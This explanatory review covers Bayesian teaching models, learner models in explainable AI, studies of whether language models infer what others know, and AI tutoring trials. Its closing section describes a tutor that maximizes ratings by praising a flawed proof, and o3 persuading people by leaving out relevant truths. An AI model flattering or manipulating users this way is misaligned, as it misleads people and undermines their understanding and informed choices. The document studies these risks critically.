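Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023), in *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a teacher of this kind and tested it on simulated learners. Each learner moves around a grid with four locked doors (green, blue, purple and yellow) and a matching key for each. Its goal is to open one particular door as quickly as possible, and it has to fetch the key first. Some learners see the whole grid, while others see only a square three or five cells wide in front of them and have to explore.

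The teacher isn't told which door the learner is trying to reach or how far the learner can see. It watches the learner in one small room, then has to help the learner in a world of nine such rooms by steering it along a route that passes some of the keys and doors. The learner then goes back to the start and acts alone, using what it saw.

At first, the teacher considers every combination of goal *g* and field of view *v* equally likely. After each action *a* that it watches, it updates its beliefs by inverse planning:

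$$b_{\text{new}}(g,v)\propto b_{\text{old}}(g,v)\,\hat{\pi}(a\mid g,v)$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the teacher's model of how learners behave. It gives the probability that a learner with that goal and view would take that action, given what the learner would have seen so far.

The teacher then considers each demonstration *d* it could give. It simulates what every possible learner would do afterwards, and calculates

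$$U(d)=\sum_{g,v}b(g,v)\,R(g,v\mid d)-c(d)$$

where *R* is the reward that learner would earn and *c*(*d*) is the cost of the demonstration. This is the same utility rule that seems to describe how children choose what to teach. A learner that opens its door after using a tenth of the steps allowed earns 0.91, and one that never opens it earns nothing. Longer demonstrations cost more, up to 0.6 for a tour of all the keys and doors. The teacher gives the demonstration with the highest *U*.

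A simplified case with made-up numbers shows how much depends on $\hat{\pi}$. The yellow key is on the left and the purple key is on the right, and only a far-sighted learner can see them from the start. The learner takes three steps left. A far-sighted learner would step left 90% of the time if it wanted yellow and 10% if it wanted purple. Suppose the teacher thinks short-sighted learners wander at random, stepping left half the time. If it considered all four combinations of eyesight and goal equally likely at first, it is now 74% sure that this learner is far-sighted and wants yellow.

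But perhaps most of the unexplored space is on the left, so a short-sighted learner would also step left 90% of the time, whichever door it wanted. A teacher that knew this would be two thirds sure that the learner was short-sighted.

Suppose the teacher can give a brief demonstration that costs 0.1 or a full tour that costs 0.4. Both kinds of learner earn 0.9 after the tour. After the brief demonstration, far-sighted learners still earn 0.9, but short-sighted learners earn only 0.2. The teacher that expects random wandering values the brief demonstration at 0.62 and the tour at 0.5, so it gives the brief demonstration. The teacher that understands exploration values them at 0.33 and 0.5, so it gives the tour. If the learner is short-sighted, the tour is worth 0.5 and the brief demonstration 0.1.

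### When a learner model does harm

Grislain and colleagues tested two versions of their teacher. The "aligned" teacher knows exactly how learners choose their actions, though not what a particular learner wants or sees. The "rational" teacher only assumes that a learner takes the shortest path to anything it has located and explores at random until then.

They compared these with an omniscient teacher and four teachers that ignore the learner's behaviour. Of those four, one gives the demonstration with the highest average utility across all possible learners, one shows everything, one imagines a random learner and teaches that learner, and one picks a demonstration at random. The table gives the average utility of each teacher's demonstrations by the width of the learner's view in cells.

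| Teacher | Full observation: 3 cells | 5 cells | Whole grid | Ten actions: 3 cells | 5 cells | Whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Aligned | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Rational | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Best for the average learner | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Shows everything | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
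| Imagines a random learner | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.76 | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Random demonstration | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

With short-sighted learners, the aligned teacher did almost as well as the omniscient one after watching the learner until it opened its door or ran out of time. The rational teacher did only slightly worse, because a learner that picks up the purple key makes its goal obvious.

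After observing only ten of the learner's actions, the aligned teacher still did better than every teacher that ignored the learner. The rational teacher did worse than the one that taught for the average learner, whatever the learner's field of view. With learners that could see the whole grid, it even did worse than the teacher that imagined a learner at random. Grislain and colleagues describe a short-sighted learner that wanted the purple door but happened to explore near the yellow key. The rational teacher concluded that it wanted the yellow door and could see the whole grid.

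A wrong learner model can therefore be worse than none. If the three kinds of learner are equally common, the ten-action results average 0.62 for the aligned teacher, 0.25 for the rational teacher and 0.43 for the one that teaches for the average learner. Suppose a designer knows that her model of learners is either as good as the aligned teacher's or as bad as the rational teacher's, but isn't sure which. She should use it only if she thinks the chance that it's good is above about 48%. Otherwise she should give every learner the same lesson until she has watched them for longer.

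The benefit of modelling the learner also depends on how heavily long demonstrations are penalised. Learners who were shown everything earned about 0.9 before the penalty was subtracted, so the teacher that shows everything scores low only because its demonstration is so long. When Grislain and colleagues cut the penalty for the longest demonstration from 0.6 to 0.1, modelling the learner made little difference.

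Even with an accurate model, a teacher may not be able to tell two learners apart. Grislain and colleagues built a version of the 20-button toy that children taught Elmo about. Some simulated learners expected exactly three buttons to play music, while others had no expectations. The two kinds sometimes behaved identically while the teacher watched. The penalty was 0.09 for demonstrating the three musical buttons and 0.6 for demonstrating all 20. Afterwards the learner pressed one button and earned 1 if it played music. A learner who was still unsure pressed a button at random, which earns 0.15 on average.

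If both learners are equally likely, the teacher should expect 0.485 from showing three buttons and 0.4 from showing all 20, so it shows three. The learner without expectations then gets 0.06 instead of 0.4. Grislain and colleagues' teacher can't ask questions, but a teacher that could ask what the learner expected could choose the right demonstration each time and average 0.655. Asking would be worthwhile if it took less than 0.17 off that average.

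The possibilities these teachers considered always included the learner's real goal and field of view, which human teachers often miss. The machine teachers therefore never met a learner with a theory they hadn't considered, such as the theory that the blocks must spell a word.

### Explanations chosen for what people will infer

Explaining an AI system is a way of teaching people how it behaves. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that confused expert players. People could see the move but not the calculations behind it. Gweon and colleagues point out that even those calculations might not correspond to any idea that human players use.

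Many methods try to bridge this gap, for example by highlighting the pixels that led a program to label a picture "bird", or by reporting that it detected feathers and wings. Gweon and colleagues argue that such methods often treat explanation as an engineering problem of getting information out of the machine, and rely on untested assumptions about human concepts. They also suggest that people may sometimes need to learn new concepts to understand what a machine has learned, as children do when they learn about numbers.

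*Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that every method of explanation has a learner model, stated or not, and that the explanation depends on how good that model is. Highlighting pixels, for instance, helps only if the viewer can tell what the highlights imply. As an alternative, the paper describes Bayesian teaching, which applies the 2014 teacher's equation to explanations and favours the one that would make the recipient's beliefs about the system most accurate.

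Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, tested this with an image classifier. People saw a picture and two possible labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and had to predict which label the classifier had chosen. To explain its choice, the researchers showed them two other pictures from each category, picked by the rule

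$$P_{\text{teacher}}(e\mid y,x)\propto f_{\text{learner}}(y\mid x,e)$$

where *x* is the picture, *y* is the label the classifier gave it and *e* is a set of four examples. The term on the right is the probability that a simulated learner who saw those examples would choose the classifier's label. The researchers used the same rule on single pixels to make maps of the parts of each picture that mattered most.

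| Predictions that were right | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Pictures the classifier got wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Pictures the classifier got right | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the classifier would label a picture the way they would. The explanations made them more likely to expect mistakes, which helped because the researchers had included twice as many of the classifier's errors as its successes. If the classifier were right 90% of the time and people's success rates on each kind of picture stayed the same, the explanations would lower the share of correct predictions from 80% to 75%. At those success rates, the explanations would help only if the classifier were wrong more than about 36% of the time.

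The experiment also gives only partial support for choosing explanations by what people will infer. Examples chosen this way worked better than random ones when the classifier was right, but not reliably when it was wrong. People got better at spotting errors because of the maps, and Yang and colleagues note that their rule for making the maps is mathematically the same as an existing method. The simulated learner was also nearly a copy of the classifier, so it could hardly represent how people differ from the classifier.

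Other researchers have tried to model the recipient more realistically. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assumed that people decide whether to rely on an AI by recalling similar cases, and chose practice cases based on that assumption. People who drew the right lessons from the practice did better at the task. Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, built models from the strategies people said they used to interpret explanations, and reports that these predicted people's decisions better than standard machine learning models did.

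Some explanations fail even when people understand them well, because they contain nothing useful. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes calculating beforehand how much an explanation could improve someone's decision. In one earlier study, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and most of the explanations could add almost nothing to what people could already work out.

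### Whether language models find out what someone knows

Grislain's teacher and Bayesian teaching rely on learner models that researchers wrote by hand, whereas a language model has to work out what someone believes from the conversation. Moore, Cooper and colleagues tested this with a game called MindGames in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025). The player persuades rather than teaches, but both involve finding out what somebody knows and wants, then choosing what to reveal.

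A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, while the target is missing four. The researchers set up each game so that the target first prefers one proposal (C), but will switch to the persuader's favourite (A) if it learns two particular missing facts, or to the remaining proposal (B) if it learns all four. The target is a simple program that believes what it is told and answers questions honestly, but volunteers nothing. The persuader can't lie to it.

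In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, and in others had to ask. Someone who revealed facts at random would win at most 7.5% of the time. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) later gave the same task to OpenAI's o3 and compared it with the 124 people from the original study.

| Games won | Persuader could see what the target knew and wanted | Persuader had to ask |
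|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o3 | 65% | 6% |

The 2025 study found a similar pattern with OpenAI's o1-preview and with DeepSeek-R1. Both won at least about 70% of games when they were given information about what the target knew and wanted, but o1-preview did significantly worse than people when it had to ask for that information. GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1 won no more than 20% of games even when they were given the information.

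The reasoning models' main problem was that they seldom asked the right questions. In games where it needed to ask, o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. A hint that it might want to ask about the target's preferences didn't help. But when it had to choose on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80% of games, though the researchers ran only 20. So o1-preview could use information about the target but usually didn't ask for it. This is a serious weakness in a tutor, because a tutor has to find out what students believe.

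OpenAI released these models in 2024 and 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so current models may well ask more questions. Puzzlingly, people did no better when they could see everything they needed, and some never won a game. Moore and colleagues suspect that many didn't fully take in the instructions. They also accept that o3 might have failed because it had trouble with planning or memory, or because the target's replies were so unhelpful.

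### Tutoring trials

Randomized trials can show whether AI tutors help students, even if nobody knows how well the tutors understand the students. Two school trials reported in 2026 found gains of very different sizes.

The LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026) randomly assigned half of 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone to use Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Students who started out stronger gained more. If that trend is a straight line, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and a student who started one below gained about 0.06.

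Of the Gemini tutor's messages, 76% contained guiding questions and 2% gave direct solutions. But the teachers planned the lessons, wrote the opening prompts, led class discussions and adapted the activities as students' needs changed, so they supplied much of the knowledge about the learners. Students shared devices in pairs, which must have made it hard to infer what each student understood.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who were behind in mathematics practised on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, while the control group continued with their usual remedial lessons. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without the AI. Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student sent it a message in only 17% of the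 exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages sent, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, which give a tutor little evidence of what a student is thinking.

Neither trial isolates the effect of modelling the learner. The Sierra Leone trial compared ordinary lessons with a whole package that included new lesson plans and work in pairs. Oreopoulos and Low say they can't separate the effects of the different parts of their programme. Part of that programme modelled the learner without any conversation, since Khan Academy used each student's test scores to choose exercises at the right level.

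Other recent trials have the same limitation. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations from tools that instructors built for problems in their own classes, but the trial was too small to tell which designs worked. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a British trial with 165 students in which human tutors checked messages drafted by an AI. According to Oreopoulos and Low, those students did at least as well as students with human tutors alone. But a tutoring chat began only after a diagnostic question had revealed a misconception, so the tutor already had a good clue about what the student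 believed.

This kind of structure may matter as much as the tutor. In a smaller experiment, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, found the most encouraging results on a later test when the AI was part of a routine that required three correct answers in a row, though even those gains were only marginally significant.

To test the effect of the learner model, researchers could give every student the same tutor and vary only the information it has about them. The tutor would have the student's own record of past mistakes, no record, or another student's record. If the tutor makes good use of a learner model, students should do best with their own record. Those with another student's record might do worse than those with none, as the simulated learners did with the rational teacher. This experiment would be easiest with systems that keep the learner model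 separate, such as one The Hechinger Report describes from a team led by a researcher named Chung. In that system, a chatbot talks to the student, while another program chooses the next problem based on the student's answers, revisions and conversations.

### Persuasion and flattery

Grislain and colleagues' teacher maximizes the learner's reward, but its method would work just as well with a different goal. It would choose the most effective sales pitch if *R* were the chance that a customer buys something, or the most effective flattery if *R* were the student's rating of the lesson. A better learner model would make the method more effective for any of these goals, so it doesn't protect against misuse.

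Suppose a student's proof has a gap in it. A tutor predicts that if it praises the proof, she will rate the reply 9 out of 10 and have a 10% chance of finding the gap. If it points to the weak step, she will rate the reply 6 out of 10 and have an 80% chance. Even with perfect predictions, a tutor that maximizes her rating will praise the proof, while one that maximizes her understanding will point to the weak step. Developers who train language models on people's ratings risk producing the first kind of tutor whenever raters reward what pleases them. The models in Kwon's study could already identify who wanted praise for a birdhouse and who wanted criticism, which is the information a flatterer would need.

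Giving students what they ask for is not enough either. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that only gave guidance, as a tutor would, avoided this harm. Students may want to finish their homework quickly, and a tutor that correctly infers this and acts on it will give them the answers. It should instead aim to improve what they can later do without help.

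The strongest recent evidence on persuasion comes from the rest of Moore and colleagues' 2026 study, where the targets were people instead of the program. In one experiment, participants played someone with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal for that person. In another, they used their own values. The table shows how often participants ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

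| | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned values, persuader had to ask | 51% | 34% |
| Assigned values, persuader could see them | 66% | 35% |
| Own values, persuader had to ask | 43% | 37% |
| Own values, persuader could see them | 94% | 54% |

o3 was significantly more persuasive than people when it could see what the target knew and wanted. When it had to ask, it was still at least as persuasive as people, but not significantly more so, even though it had almost never persuaded the program. It didn't do this by learning more about the targets. With assigned values, it asked only 0.4 questions per game when it needed to ask, and revealed 4.4 facts, compared with 1.9 for human persuaders. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same conversations would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time.

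A language model can therefore persuade people without understanding them well, though knowing more about them may still help. In games where people used their own values, o3's success rose from 43% to 94% when it had their survey answers and information about what they knew. That comparison is shaky because the 94% comes from only 18 games, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers added back games they had excluded.

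Some of o3's success was probably harmless. When two proposals looked equally good, the program always kept its first choice, whereas people could switch to the persuader's with no apparent loss. People also tended to volunteer what they cared about. In the experiment with assigned values, they never made a worse choice than the program would have made with the same information, and in 19% of games they made a better one. But the researchers built the games so that anyone with assigned values who chose the persuader's proposal would have preferred another one if they had known all the facts.

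A rule against lying wouldn't prevent this. In the original game the persuader couldn't lie and won by choosing which truths to leave out, much as the adult in the museum misled children by showing them only the squeak. A better test of a system would compare what people choose after talking to it with what they would have chosen if they had known everything relevant. That comparison is easy in MindGames, because the researchers know which proposal a fully informed target would pick. For a mathematics tutor, a later exam without help is a reasonable substitute. The comparison is much harder for advice about politics or personal life, where a language model may be good at predicting what will persuade someone but nobody knows what that person would choose if fully informed.
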